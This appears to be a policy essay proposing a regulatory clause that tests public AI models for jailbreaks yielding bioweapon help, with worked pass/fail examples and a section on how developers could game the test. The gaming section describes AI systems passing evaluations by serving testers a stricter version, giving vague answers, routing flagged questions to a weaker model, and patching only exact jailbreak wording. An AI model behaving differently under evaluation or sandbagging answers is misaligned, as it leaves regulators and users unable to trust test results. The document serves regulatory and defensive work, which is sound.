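| Harm and attacker | This clause covers help with making or releasing a biological weapon, sought by a person with a biology degree, experience of jailbreaking, an ordinary account and 40 hours to spend. |
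| Models covered | It applies to every public model, old or new, that the regulator finds would give such help with its safeguards off. |
| Measure | A jailbreak counts if it gets useful answers to at least 10 of 20 secret questions. A useful answer has at least half the relevant detail that the model gives with its safeguards off. |
| Threshold and test budget | Thirty testers work separately for 40 hours each. The developer may offer the model to the public only if none of them finds such a jailbreak, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than one such attacker in ten would succeed. |
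| Testers | The regulator chooses the testers and the developer pays for them. They attack the version that the public will use. |
| False refusals | The model may refuse at most 10 of 10,000 ordinary harmless requests, and at most 10 of 500 from any listed profession. |
| Detection | The developer's monitoring must flag at least 24 of the 30 testers within their first ten hours. |
| Repair | Within 72 hours of a report, the developer must block a working jailbreak or close the affected topic. |
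| Retesting | The regulator repeats the test every six months, and within 30 days of a major change to the model or the listing of a new attack method. |
| Improvement | The developer must add any further safeguard unless its cost, including the cost to honest users, is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. |
| Exception | The regulator's director may excuse a jailbreak whose answers add nothing to public sources. The director must sign and publish the reasons, and the exception ends after a year. |

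The original sentence made every successful jailbreak a breach of the law. Under the rewritten clause, the 72-hour period begins when someone discovers a jailbreak after release, and the developer breaks the law only by missing the deadline.

### One model that passes and one that fails

Imagine a developer submits a model and none of the 30 testers finds a jailbreak that counts. The best attempt gets useful answers to six of the 20 questions. The model refuses seven of the 10,000 ordinary requests and eight of the 500 from virologists, and the monitoring system flags 26 of the 30 testers in time. The regulator allows the release.

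Two months later a hobbyist posts a jailbreak that gets 12 useful answers. The developer learns of it the same day and blocks it 40 hours later. The developer has complied with the law throughout, even though its model was "capable of being jailbroken".

Under the clause, nearly one attacker in ten might still succeed within a week in the worst case. If the developer caught 80% of attackers regardless of their skill, about one in 50 would succeed unnoticed. The real figure could be higher, because people who are good at beating filters are probably also good at avoiding detection. If legislators find that risk unacceptable for a biological weapon, they can pay for more testers or keep the capability out of the public version.

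Suppose a second developer's model resists 29 testers, but the thirtieth finds a jailbreak in hour 31 that gets useful answers to 13 questions. The developer objects that one successful tester in 30 is a good result, and that all the information is in textbooks. The director finds that four of the answers contain practical details that no public source gives, so the exception does not apply and the regulator refuses the release.

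The developer then widens its filter. The jailbreak stops working, and a new group of 30 testers finds no others. But the model now refuses 45 of the 500 virologists' requests, and the limit is 10, so it fails again. The developer has to build a more precise filter or offer help with virology only to researchers whose identity it has checked.

This developer may have been unlucky the first time. Even if only one attacker in a hundred could break a model, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of 30 testers did. The clause allows such mistakes because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as American food law does for additives. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a safeguard considerably better than the threshold requires.

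### How a developer might game the clause

The simplest way for a developer to game the requirement is to retake the test until the model passes. A model that one attacker in ten could break has about a 4% chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 58% chance of passing at least one of 20 separate tests. The regulator should therefore register each test before it begins, count failed tests as well as successful ones, and allow a new test only after the developer has made a real change.

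A developer might also give testers a stricter version than the one it sells. Carmakers have done something similar, using software that cut engine emissions when it detected an official test. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot recognise as theirs, and by repeating some of their attacks after release.

Unskilled testers would make any model look robust. The regulator can check their skill by first giving them an unidentified older model with a known flaw. If most of them fail to break it, their failure to break the new model is weak evidence that it is robust. Testers who hope for future work from the developer have a reason to test its model less thoroughly, so the regulator should assign testers at random and bar them from working for the company for some time after. This risk is plausible. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered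 buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion.

A model could meet the limits on false refusals by giving vague answers or by passing questions to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does when its filters flag them. The regulator should therefore count an answer as a refusal if it is much less useful than the one the model would give without safeguards.

Repairs are also easy to fake. A developer could block the exact wording of a reported jailbreak without fixing the underlying flaw, so the regulator should try a few hundred reworded versions before accepting the repair. A developer could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks, for example by threatening to sue them. The law should protect researchers who report in good faith, and the time allowed for a repair should start when a jailbreak appears in public, even if nobody has reported it to the company.

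A developer might also offer "restricted" access to anyone who ticks a box, which would move most of its customers outside the jailbreak test. The regulator could prevent this by capping the number of restricted accounts and checking a sample of them.

If the penalties are small enough, a developer can break the requirement without looking for ways around it. At $200 an hour, the 1,200 hours of testing would cost $240,000, little compared with the cost of building a leading model. But delaying a launch by several months could cost far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million, so a company might release the model and pay the fine. To prevent that, the regulator needs the power to stop a release, or fines that rise with the company's revenue, as they do in Europe.
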